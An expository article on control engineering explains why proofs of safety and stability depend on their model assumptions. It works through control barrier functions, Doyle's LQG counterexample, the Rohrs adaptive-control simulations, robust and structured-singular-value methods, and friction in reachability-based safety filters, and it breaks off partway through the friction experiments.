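# When the assumptions behind a safety guarantee are wrong about the world

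## What a safety guarantee says and what it takes for granted

In control engineering, a safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a machine will never enter a state its designers have ruled out. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists such proofs for ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. All of them are conditional, because they prove facts about equations that model the machine and its surroundings. The machine is safe if the equations describe it well enough, but if they don't, it may be dangerous even though the proof is mathematically correct. Some safety arguments for AI systems are conditional in the same way, but they depend on a premise about what an AI model can or cannot do instead of on equations of motion.

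### The parts of a guarantee

The *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are usually enough. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes over time, normally a differential equation. A *controller* is the program that sets the machine's commands, such as the current to a motor. A *disturbance* is any influence on the state that the controller does not set, such as wind.

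*Feedback* connects these. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot's sensors measure its body and surroundings, the controller computes a command, actuators (motors, grippers) apply it, and fresh measurements of the result inform the next command. The controller never has the true state, only a *state estimate*, which is a best guess computed from the sensor readings. Engineers call the physical machine the *plant* to distinguish it from the equations on paper.

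A controller that uses feedback can run well for a long time with a poor model, because it keeps correcting its errors. A thermostat, for example, can hold a room at 20 °C with no model of the windows. Running well is therefore only weak evidence that a controller's model is right.

To pin down "safe", the designer picks a *safe set*: the states the machine may be in. A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside it for all later time. The general form of a guarantee is then:

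> For every system in an assumed class, if the state starts in the safe set, it stays there.

The assumed class may contain one exact set of equations or a range of them. The *uncertainty set* is the range of errors and disturbances that the guarantee covers. Testing alone cannot show that a guarantee holds "for all later time". Kim (2026) points out in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that a robot that succeeds in a million trials can fail on the next one if nobody has proved invariance.

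Checking invariance trajectory by trajectory would take forever, so engineers look for a *certificate*, a mathematical object from which safety follows if the model is right. A common one is the *control barrier function* (CBF). This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller must choose commands such that

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

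where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. The fastest fall the inequality permits is h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero and never arrives. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, prove the general result from what happens at the boundary: h is zero there, so the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, and no trajectory can head outwards.

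A *safety filter* often enforces the rule. It passes the ordinary controller's command if the inequality holds, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. To check the inequality, the filter computes dh/dt from the model, so an error in the model can make the check wrong.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall 2 m from its starting point. Let x be the distance it has covered and u the speed that the controller commands. The model could hardly be simpler: the robot moves at the commanded speed, dx/dt = u. Take h = 2 − x, the remaining gap. The gap shrinks at rate u, so the CBF condition becomes

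u ≤ α(2 − x).

With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s at the start, 1 m/s at the halfway point and 10 cm/s when 10 cm remain. If it always drives at the limit, the gap is 27 cm after two seconds and 1.3 cm after five, and it never reaches zero.

If the actuator is 20% stronger than assumed, then dx/dt = 1.2u, but the filter still caps the command at α(2 − x). At that cap, the gap to the wall shrinks like e^(−1.2αt), which is faster than the rule allows. The robot therefore violates the barrier inequality throughout its approach, but it never crosses the wall. Even a motor twice as strong as assumed wouldn't push it across, because the error multiplies the command, and the permitted command goes to zero at the wall.

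In the next example, the motor is restored, but the robot has a drift of 0.1 m/s towards the wall that the model leaves out, perhaps because the floor slopes. Now dx/dt = u + 0.1. When the gap reaches zero, the filter permits a command of zero at most, but the robot is still moving at 0.1 m/s. Starting from x = 0 at the speed limit, it reaches the wall after about three seconds. A solid wall would stop it with a bump. If the limit is only a line on the floor, the robot rolls over it and comes to rest 0.1 m past, where the filter commands a reverse speed that cancels the drift. In general, the overshoot is the drift divided by α.

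The drift is only a twentieth of the robot's starting speed, yet it breaks the guarantee, but the 20% motor error does not. So the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. The proof for the exact model assumes dx/dt = u, which is false in both cases, so we can't use it to judge which error is dangerous.

Someone has to redo the analysis with the error included, and Xu and colleagues do this in general form. If the error is small enough and vanishes as the state approaches the boundary from outside, the original safe set stays invariant. If the error persists at the boundary, the guarantee holds only for a larger set, which grows with the error. For the drifting robot, that larger set is everything up to 2.1 m.

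Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, divide the error slightly differently. They write the true dh/dt as the model's value plus one term that multiplies the command and another that does not. The strong motor produces the first term, and the drift produces the second. Errors that multiply the command are not always benign. In simulation, they shifted a Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the controller, and the filter no longer kept the vehicle within its tilt limits. A plausible reason is that a wall robot at the edge of its safe set only has to stop, while a tipping Segway has to push back by the right amount.

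The obvious way to correct for drift is to subtract a *margin* from the cap on the command, making it α(2 − x) − 0.1. This keeps the robot on the right side of the line, assuming the drift is at most 0.1 m/s. If the drift is 0.15 m/s, the robot ends up 5 cm over. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the step-by-step version of this rule, in which the filter subtracts a margin from the predicted next value of h before testing it. The state stays in the safe set if the harm from model error never exceeds the margin. But the harm at each step can be observed only after the command has gone out.

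### When a guarantee carries over

Writers on control often use "system" for both the machine and the equations. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, insists on separating them. In that thesis a system is what perfect, continuous measurement of the physical quantities would yield. A model is a rule that assigns to each state and command a *set* of possible rates of change, and the set may contain a single value (an exact model) or many. The model is valid if the system's actual rate of change always lies in the set. Three conditions then suffice for the real system to be safe:

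- the model is valid wherever the system operates;
- the state starts inside a set that the controller can keep invariant;
- the command that actually reaches the plant is safe for every behavior the model allows.

No proof can establish the first condition. Gurriet says that only experiment can support it, and only with finite confidence. The exact model of the wall robot fails this condition under both errors, because the robot's true speed is never exactly u. The robot with the strong motor was still safe, but the original proof did not guarantee that it would be.

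Gurriet also tried this on hardware, with a Segway fitted with a third wheel so that it could only roll back and forth. The safe set covered positions within 3 m of the start and speeds up to 3 m/s, and the ordinary controller commanded full current towards the edge. A filter built for a mass between 70 and 75 kg kept the empty vehicle safe. Adding a 57 kg weight put the real mass outside that range, and the vehicle left the safe set. Gurriet then used the same theorem but rebuilt the filter's invariant set for 70 to 130 kg, and the vehicle stayed safe with and without the weight.

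A related condition compares whole trajectories instead of rates of change. A model is *reachset-conformant* if the set of outputs it can produce at each moment contains every output the real system can produce. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is sufficient because if the model can't produce a dangerous output, neither can the real system. It is necessary if every safety property must transfer. If the real system can produce an output at some moment when the model cannot, a property that forbids that output at that moment holds for the model but fails for the real system. A particular property can still transfer without conformance, as it did with the strong motor.

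According to the same paper, engineers can check containment only on the samples they have. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates the model's set on measurements and adds a statistical guarantee, which it demonstrates on a car-brake test bench.

A proof has to cover everything in the assumed class, so a class that is too large can rule out useful behavior. A wall robot that must allow for a 2 m/s drift, for example, may never leave its starting point. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a trade-off in which a model that accounts for more behavior is more likely to be relevant to the real system but is harder to verify. If the model misses the behavior that matters, the verification result may have no bearing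 on whether the system is safe.

### What can be wrong

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the conditional form in one line of logic: if the model has the property, and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and world, then the deployed system has the property. If the proof is correct, the deployed system can lack the property only when those assumptions fail. For the wall robot, the assumptions are roughly as follows.

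| Kind of assumption | What the proof supposes | One way it could be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equations | Speed follows the command at once | The robot has inertia and needs room to brake |
| Parameters | The motor delivers exactly the commanded speed | It delivers 20% more, or the wheels have less friction than assumed |
| Sensing | The controller has the true x | A biased sensor puts the robot 5 cm further back than it is |
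| Actuation and timing | Any permitted speed is available, and commands update continuously | Each command stays in force for most of a second |
| Disturbance bounds | Nothing else moves the robot | The floor slopes |
| Data | Measurements behind the model still apply | Someone calibrated the motor on carpet, and the robot now runs on tile |

"Started in the safe set" is an assumption as well, and easy to overlook.

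Errors from different rows of the table can combine. Suppose the robot holds each command for 0.9 seconds, with α = 1 per second. With an exact motor, it covers 1.8 m on the first command, then slows down and never crosses the wall. With the 20% stronger motor, it covers 2.16 m on the first command and goes through the wall, though neither error alone would take it that far. Timing also mattered for Gurriet's Segway, where a filter designed for a control loop of 0.01 seconds kept the vehicle inside its invariant set at that rate but failed to when the loop took 0.1 seconds.

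Li and colleagues extracted 423 of these assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and sorted them into 14 kinds. Assumptions about modeling made up 53.8% of the labels they assigned. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%, although many of the guarantees depend directly on what the machine can measure. One paper they single out as explicit proves safety provided that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, a condition an engineer could check. Li and colleagues warn that their broad "abstraction" label may include some sensing assumptions, and that page limits may explain why some assumptions went unstated. The imbalance is probably too large for these factors to explain all of it.

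### False theorems, and true theorems about something else

A guarantee can also fail because the mathematics is wrong. Platzer gives the example of a seemingly obvious claim that a ball which starts at height H and bounces will always stay between the ground and H. The claim is false as stated, because a ball thrown upwards at the start rises above H. It can be proved if one adds the assumptions that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that each bounce preserves the ball's speed. Errors also occur in published work. The first page of the paper by Xu and colleagues carries a notice that its Theorem 3 needed a correction.

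Kim describes a subtler case, where the theorem is true because its hypothesis already contains the conclusion. It assumes that a controller exists which keeps the robot safe, and concludes that the robot is safe. This happens in practice when someone picks h from the geometry of the scene and never checks that the motors can satisfy the inequality everywhere in the set. Kim's example is a robot right at the wall, heading into it at the speed of light, with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s². The theorem still counts this robot as safe, because it assumes a safe controller exists. For a robot that has to brake, the true safe set must depend on speed: the gap has to be at least v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration. The earlier wall robot, which stops the instant its command is zero, doesn't need this gap. Kim complains that published demonstrations often use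 robots of that kind to support claims about machines with inertia.

The overloaded Segway is a different kind of failure. The theorem was true and its hypotheses were satisfiable, but it described a lighter vehicle. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, checked their collision-avoidance proofs with a theorem prover, software that verifies every step of a derivation. They say this reduces the safety of the robot to the question of whether they chose the right physical model. Verification, like simulation, cannot show that a model is realistic. A prover would reject the first version of the bouncing-ball claim, but it would accept a proof about a 75 kg Segway no matter how much extra weight the real one carried.

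## Errors in the equations of motion

The overloaded Segway carried 57 kg that its model left out. Control engineers learned in the 1970s and 1980s that much smaller errors can do as much harm. In a 1978 counterexample by John Doyle, an error of about 1% in one number is enough. In simulations that a group at MIT published a few years later, omitting two motions that die out in a fraction of a second is also enough, even though the model has the slow part of the machine exactly right.

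Both cases concern *stability*, the property that the state settles after a disturbance instead of growing without limit. Stability differs from safety, but a machine whose state grows without limit will eventually leave any safe set of limited size.

### Optimal control when the controller measures every state

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is a standard method for designing a controller. It uses a model of the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B are tables of constants. The designer chooses how to weight the squares of the state and the command, and the method returns the controller that minimizes their weighted sum over time. That controller always has the form u = −Kx, with constant K.

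Nothing in the recipe mentions errors in A or B, yet LQR controllers tolerate large ones. To see why, imagine cutting the feedback loop at the motor, sending in a sine wave and watching what comes back after one trip through the plant and the controller. The wave returns larger or smaller (its *gain*) and shifted in time (its *phase*). A single complex number ℓ describes both, with a different value at each frequency. If ℓ = −1 at some frequency, a wave of that frequency reproduces itself on every trip, and the loop is on the edge of instability. For an LQR controller, the *return-difference inequality* keeps ℓ at a distance of at least 1 from the point −1, at every frequency. Two margins follow from this:

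- **Gain.** ℓ can never lie on the real line between −2 and 0. A motor that is k times as strong as assumed multiplies ℓ by k, so only a k of one half or less can bring it to −1. The motor may be any amount too strong, and up to half too weak. Engineers call a factor of two 6 dB.
- **Phase.** Where ℓ has size 1, it is at least 60° around the circle from −1. A wave can therefore arrive up to 60° late, which is a sixth of a cycle, before the loop becomes unstable.

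According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, P. K. Wong proved the gain result in a 1975 master's thesis, and the phase result followed in 1976. Both hold even if every motor on the machine is off by a different amount at once. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended the unlimited upper gain margin to a broad class of nonlinear machines. Engineers still rely on these margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR design for an aircraft with a rival whose margins were just as large on the plant tested. It cites as an advantage of the LQR that the inequality guarantees its margins at every flight condition.

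All of this assumes that the controller measures the whole state.

### Adding an optimal state estimator

Most machines measure only part of their state. A position sensor, for example, doesn't measure speed. Designers usually estimate the rest with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects it by the difference between the measured and predicted output. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian with known strength, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error. Feeding the filter's estimate to an LQR controller gives the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) design, and the separation principle proves that the combination is optimal even though the two parts are designed separately. Bernhardsson and Åström write in *Control System Design* that LQG became popular because it was automatic, worked for machines with many inputs and outputs,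 and suited spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models often existed.

An engineer could reasonably have hoped that the LQR margins would survive. Doyle showed that none of them does, using a plant with two states, one command and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the true strength of the actuator. The controller's model has m = 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q asks for an aggressive controller. The LQR half of the design comes out as u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates and

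f = 2 + √(4 + q).

The Kalman filter corrects the predicted rate of change of both states by d·(y − x̂₁), where

d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

When m = 1, the estimation error fades at its own pace regardless of the commands. When m differs from 1, every command pushes the plant by (m − 1)u more than the filter predicts. The filter multiplies the resulting discrepancy by d, the controller multiplies it by f, and the result goes back into the plant. So the product df decides how much an error in m matters. Stability depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial in which m appears only in the last two coefficients, and both of these have to be positive:

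d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10. The conditions become 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0 and 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so the loop is unstable if m is below 0.92 or above 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for stability, and the complete test raises the lower limit to 0.93. If the actuator is 2% too strong, the state doubles about every 16 seconds. If it is 10% too weak, the state oscillates with growing swings.

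A controller that measured both states could use the same f = 10 and stay stable for any m above 0.2. The loss of robustness therefore comes from adding the estimator, although the estimator is also optimal. Increasing q and σ narrows the range without limit. In a discrete-time version of the example, *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) found that the gain could vary only between 0.9802 and 1.0007, and the phase by only 0.07°.

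Any particular LQG design tolerates some error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives a bound on how much, but the bound depends on the plant and the design. Doyle ruled out any margin that an engineer can quote without computing it. According to lecture notes from MIT (2010), an LQG controller may work very well when the plant's gain is 1 and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1.

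### Are fragile designs rare?

Model predictive control, now common in industry, often pairs an optimizer with a state estimator in much the same way, but its users say little about vanishing stability margins. Perhaps engineers who choose sensible weights seldom end up with a fragile design.

For Doyle's plant, neither d nor f can be smaller than 4, so no choice of q and σ gives a loop that stays stable with an actuator 6.25% too strong or 12.5% too weak. The example is odd in that one disturbance affects both states equally. If the disturbance enters only through the actuator, which is more usual, the ordinary choice q = σ = 1 still gives a loop that is stable only when the actuator's strength is between 0.91 and 1.08 times its assumed value. Raising σ to a million million widens the range to between 0.47 and 167, close to what the LQR achieves with both states measured. In this method,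 called *loop transfer recovery*, the designer builds the filter for a fictitious disturbance far larger than any real one and accepts that it is no longer optimal for the real noise. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes the considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins in this and other ways.

A conventional hand-tuned PID controller, which combines the measured error with its integral and derivative, can keep Doyle's plant stable at any actuator strength above a third of the assumed one, using the same single sensor. The fragility in this example therefore comes from the design method. But *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that some plants lack robustness under any controller. It also shows that fragility makes a plant harder to learn from data. In the paper's version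 of Doyle's example, one small number sets both the penalty on commands and the sensor noise. Making it 100 times smaller multiplies by about 1,000 the unavoidable loss in performance from learning with a fixed amount of data.

One family of examples can't show how common fragile designs are in industry, but it does show that natural-looking weights are no protection.

Engineers ran into the problem before they could explain it. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study for the Trident submarine in which an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They also cite *The stochastic control of the F-8C aircraft* (1977), a design study for the F-8C Crusader fighter, in which Athans, Castanon and colleagues concluded by admitting "certain theoretical weaknesses" and recommending that designers modify the result with common sense. Safonov and Fan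 blame both disappointments on neglected margins. They made this diagnosis two decades later, and for the Trident they relied on remarks by Michael Athans, a consultant on the project. But the diagnosis fits their account of how engineers were trained at the time. They write that by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older frequency-based methods, in which the margin was an integral part of the theory.

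### Controllers that tune themselves

Doyle's model has the right equations with a wrong number in them. An adaptive controller seems to be the natural cure for that, because it adjusts its own gains while the machine runs. In the *model reference* version, the designer specifies how the machine ought to respond, and the controller computes the command from the reference input r and the measured output y:

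u = k_r·r + k_y·y

Let e be the difference between the measured output and the desired one. The gains then change according to

dk_r/dt = −r·e and dk_y/dt = −y·e,

where for simplicity the speed of adaptation is 1. If the output is too high while r is positive, for instance, k_r falls.

In the late 1970s several groups proved that schemes of this kind are stable even if the designer doesn't know the plant's parameters. But the proofs require the designer to know the plant's *relative degree*, which is the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros. At high frequencies, the output lags behind the command by 90° for each unit of relative degree. In the simplest scheme the relative degree is one and the relevant lag never exceeds 90°. A system with that property can't put out more energy than it takes in, and neither can the adaptation rule. A loop made of two such systems is stable whatever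 their gains, so the proof doesn't need to limit the gains.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no engineer knows the relative degree of a physical machine, because every machine has some extra lag at high frequencies that the model omits. They identified two ways in which the adaptation rule and this lag together cause instability. Both arise because the rule multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If the product has a nonzero average, the integral grows without bound, however small the signals are.

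In the *phase* mechanism, the output and the error contain a sine wave of the same frequency, and the adaptation amplifies that wave more and more over time. This is harmless unless the rest of the loop delays the wave by 180°. The feedback then reinforces the wave instead of opposing it, and once the total amplification exceeds 1, every signal in the loop grows without bound.

The *drift* mechanism works at any frequency. A lasting disturbance on the output y leaves an error e that never goes away. The disturbance appears in both y and e, so the product y·e contains the square of the disturbance, which is never negative. As a result, k_y keeps falling until the plant becomes unstable.

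### The simulations

Rohrs and colleagues tested this on a plant that the designer assumes is first-order, with the transfer function 2/(s + 1). The real plant has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which is nearly 1 at low frequencies. This factor adds two poles, at −15 ± 2j, whose motions die out about 15 times faster than the one in the model.

In the model, the system is stable for any fixed k_y below 0.5, and more feedback only makes the response faster. The real plant becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. The simulations started with k_y at −0.65, far from either limit.

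| Reference input | Disturbance on the output | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin(8t) | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | Unstable through the phase mechanism |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin(8t) | Unstable through drift |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Unstable through drift, after a long quiet period |
| 2.0 | 0.1 sin(8t), with slower and less damped extra poles | Unstable through drift |

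With the starting gains, the plant delays a wave by 180° at 16.1 rad/s, so that frequency is dangerous in either the reference input or the disturbance. At 8 rad/s the lag is smaller, and the controller handled the reference input but not the disturbance. With a constant reference, Rohrs and colleagues found no disturbance frequency at which the gains stopped drifting, and shrinking the disturbance only postpones the instability.

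In the run with the constant disturbance, the measured output is 3/(1 − 2k_y) while the loop is settled. The desired output is zero, so this is also the measured error, and k_y falls at a rate equal to the square of the error. It takes about 800 seconds for k_y to go from −0.65 to −17, and over that time the error shrinks from 1.3 to less than 0.1. Someone who watched only the error would think the controller was improving until it failed.

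### What the critics made of it

In an MIT report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. In the 1985 version, they limit this conclusion to the algorithms "as they are presented in the literature" and ask how the adaptive systems already in use differ from the theoretical ones. They recommend adaptive control only where something else can guarantee stability, such as a switch to a backup controller with known behavior.

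After the paper, the journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, who accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant reference input carries only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so many pairs of gains fit the data equally well. A disturbance can move the controller along this line of equivalent pairs until it reaches an unstable one. A sine wave carries enough information for two parameters, and the extra poles cause no trouble if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough to outweigh the noise. Where the designer can't choose the reference input, Åström suggested monitoring how informative it is and, when it isn't informative enough, either adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off. Several practical systems already did this.

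Brian Anderson had published a related idea in 1982. If the input is informative enough, an adaptive loop that matches its model is *exponentially* stable, meaning that errors shrink by at least a fixed fraction per second. Such a loop can tolerate some modeling error and some disturbance without losing stability. Rohrs and colleagues agreed but replied that the amount may be extremely small. They added that the high-frequency waves that destabilized their plant would also count as informative by the usual measure, so the input has to be informative at low frequencies.

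The two sides disagreed more about what lesson to draw than about the facts. The original proofs were correct, but their premise about relative degree is false for every real machine. Åström's remedy relies instead on a premise about how informative the input is. This is an improvement because a computer can check the input while the machine runs, whereas nobody can establish a real machine's exact relative degree.

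### Proving stability for a set of plants

A more general repair is to stop proving things about one model. The designer describes an uncertainty set and proves that the loop is stable for every plant in it. Suppose the real plant equals the model multiplied by (1 + Δ), where Δ is a relative error that may differ from frequency to frequency. The designer doesn't know Δ but supplies a bound W on its size at each frequency. Let T measure how large a command wave comes back for each unit of wave that the error injects at the actuator. The *small-gain theorem* then guarantees stability if the error is itself stable and

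|T|·W < 1 at every frequency.

The reason is simple. A wave that travels once around the loop through the error comes back smaller, so it dies out.

In Doyle's example with d = f = 10, |T| peaks at 100, so the theorem allows an error of 1% and certifies actuator strengths between 0.99 and 1.01. The true range is 0.93 to 1.01. The certified upper limit is exact, but the lower limit is too strict because the test depends only on the size of the error, so it treats a weak actuator as being as dangerous as a strong one.

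The Rohrs plant shows how much depends on W. Suppose k_y is fixed and W is exactly the size of the error that the two missing poles cause. Values of k_y down to about −17 then pass the test, which is practically the true limit. If the engineer doubles W to be careful, only values down to about −3.2 pass. The controller reduces a constant disturbance by a factor of 35 at k_y = −17 but only by about 7 at −3.2, so doubling W loses most of the performance. If the engineer instead sets W to half that size of the error, every negative k_y passes, including the values below −17 at which the real plant is unstable. The theorem is true in all three cases, but it now assumes that W is large enough rather than that the model is exact, and a wrong W is no easier to spot in the proof than a wrong model was.

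The shape of the set of assumed errors matters as well as its size. Suppose a machine has two uncertain actuators, A and B. An error of size a in A disturbs B with strength 0.1·a, and an error of size b in B disturbs A with strength 10·b. A signal that goes once around through both errors is multiplied by 0.1·a·10·b, which equals a·b. An engineer who varies one actuator at a time finds no limit on the error, because a·b is zero whenever either error is zero. If both errors may occur, the machine can become unstable once both reach size 1. The small-gain test, applied to the two errors lumped together, guarantees stability only for errors below size 0.1. Its limit is lower because the lumped set includes errors that cannot occur in this machine, such as one that connects the strong path directly to itself, and an error of size 0.1 there would multiply the signal by 10 × 0.1 = 1.

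The *structured singular value*, written μ, takes account of where each error can occur. It is one divided by the size of the smallest error with the stated structure that makes the loop unstable. In this example μ is 1, which is the right answer. Safonov and Fan date Doyle's counterexample to one-loop-at-a-time testing to 1979 and the name and symbol for μ to 1982. The weakness of one-loop-at-a-time testing matters in practice because a change in an aircraft's speed or altitude alters the effectiveness of all its control surfaces together. Computing μ is harder than applying the small-gain test. The standard method rescales the signals to find the tightest small-gain bound, which Doyle showed is exact for up to three complex-valued errors. The engineer has to supply the structure, and if it leaves out a route by which A's error can leak into B, μ will be too small and the loop will seem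 safer than it is.

### Barrier functions with a compensation term

The same repair works for control barrier functions. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, write the robust condition as

dh/dt (according to the model) ≥ −α·h + c,

where the compensation term c has to be at least as large as the harm that the model error can do to dh/dt. If the error acts like a push of size at most p, then c = p·‖∇h‖ is enough, where ‖∇h‖ measures how steeply h changes with the state. The margin of 0.1 m/s for the drifting wall robot was the simplest case of this.

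Alan and colleagues also work out what happens if the designer's bound is wrong. The state stays where h ≥ h*, and h* is negative if the bound is too small and positive if it is too large. For the wall robot with α = 1 per second, h* is the assumed drift minus the true drift, so a filter built for 0.2 m/s when the true drift is 0.1 m/s stops the robot 10 cm short of the line. Their simulation uses an upright pendulum, with a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod, that is pushed sideways with a force of up to 2 N. The pendulum stayed in the safe set with the correct bound, left it with half that bound, and stayed within a smaller part of it with twice that bound.

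Alan and colleagues list eleven terms from the literature that compensate for model error. One uses a limit on how fast the error can change from one state to the next, another uses the error band of an estimator that tracks the disturbance, and others assume that the error is a mixture of known functions. Each term removes the need for an exact model but requires a bound on the error or knowledge of its form, and Alan and colleagues concede that such properties may be hard to estimate in practice. Measurement-robust barrier functions add a comparable term for errors in the state estimate.

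Some errors, such as delays, are not well described as a push of limited force. The harm a delay does depends on what the controller commanded a moment earlier. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, simulated a point mass that has to pass a round obstacle. The filter steered it past safely when commands took effect at once. With an unmodeled delay of 0.13 seconds, the commands began to oscillate near the obstacle and the mass went slightly into the forbidden region. With longer delays, it went further in.

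Their uncertainty set limits how far the delayed command can differ from the intended one at each frequency, much as W does. They fitted this limit to ten delays between 0.013 and 0.13 seconds. With the filter built on it, the system oscillated less and took a wider path around the obstacle.

Besides causing the detour, the larger set may leave the new condition with no solution. In the ordinary CBF rule, a stronger command in the right direction always helps if the motors can deliver it. Here the possible error grows with the command, so at some moments there may be no command that satisfies the condition, even with unlimited force. Adjusting a tuning constant can make a solution more likely, but it also widens the detour. Seiler and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only if the filter finds a permitted command at every instant. If it doesn't, the machine needs a fallback that their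 proof does not cover.

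## Friction that differs from the assumed value

Friction depends on both the tire and the road, so it can change quickly, while an actuator's strength or a pair of missing poles stays much the same from one day to the next. An engineer who measures friction perfectly in the morning may have the wrong value after it rains.

The *friction coefficient* μ is the largest force that a tire can exert along the road, divided by the load, which is the force pressing the tire onto the road. Braking and steering share this limit. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a *friction circle*, in which the braking force and the sideways force are the two shorter sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse can't exceed μ times the load. A car that uses 80% of its grip to turn therefore has 60% left for braking,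 since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

On a flat road, the tires can slow a car by at most a = μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so the stopping distance v²/(2a) from speed v becomes

v²/(2μg)

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 22.7 m to brake to a stop if the friction coefficient μ is 0.9, and 34.0 m if μ is 0.6. A certificate that assumes μ = 0.9 will classify the car as safe when it is 25 m from an obstacle. If μ is really 0.6, no controller can stop the car in time, and it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s even under full braking.

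Unlike the wall robot, a car has to produce a force to stop, and an error in μ means the available force differs from what was assumed. When the car brakes and slows less than expected, it may already be in a state from which it can't recover.

### Computing which states a car can recover from

The braking formula covers a straight road. On a bend, with steering that takes time to turn, engineers can use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which finds the recoverable states by working backwards in time. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a car that has to stay between the edges of a track. The car's state z consists of eight numbers, including its position, speed, heading and steering angle. The margin ℓ(z) is the distance from the car's center of gravity to the nearer edge, and is negative off the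 track.

The *value function* V(z) is the smallest margin the car will have over the next 12 seconds if the controller makes the best choices against the worst disturbance of limited size. The controller can keep the car on the track if V is positive, but the disturbance can force it off if V is negative.

To compute V, one starts at the end of the 12 seconds, where V is simply ℓ, and steps backwards 0.05 seconds at a time:

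V(z, k) = min{ ℓ(z), max over commands u of min over disturbances d of V(next state, k + 1) }

The outer minimum is there because a state can't be safer than its present margin, or than the best next state the controller can guarantee. For a car that brakes in a straight line without disturbances, V is the gap to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/(2μg). At 20 m/s and 25 m from the obstacle, V is +2.3 m if μ = 0.9 and −9.0 m if μ = 0.6.

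A grid with 100 values for each of the eight state variables would have 10¹⁶ cells, so Sahin and colleagues train a neural network to approximate V instead. Its inputs include μ, which can range from 0.4 to 2.0, and the shape of the track ahead, so one network can work for many roads. Because the network only approximates V, they treat it as an uncertified certificate and report how often it works.

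The safety filter tests 129 candidate commands, one of which is the driver's own. For each candidate it predicts the state a short time Δt ahead and requires that

V(predicted state) ≥ (1 − 3Δt)·V(present state),

and also that the predicted V is not negative. This is a step-by-step version of the barrier condition, with α = 3 per second. The filter applies the passing command closest to the driver's, and if none passes, it uses a recovery policy that the researchers trained along with V. The assumed μ affects both the predicted state and its value, so a wrong μ can spoil the check twice.

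### Eighty-one pairs of true and assumed friction

In simulation, Sahin and colleagues varied the true friction and the assumed friction independently. Each took nine values from 0.52 to 1.32, and they ran 30 trials for each of the 81 pairs. They tuned the ordinary controller badly so that, without the filter, it would overdrive the tires and leave the track.

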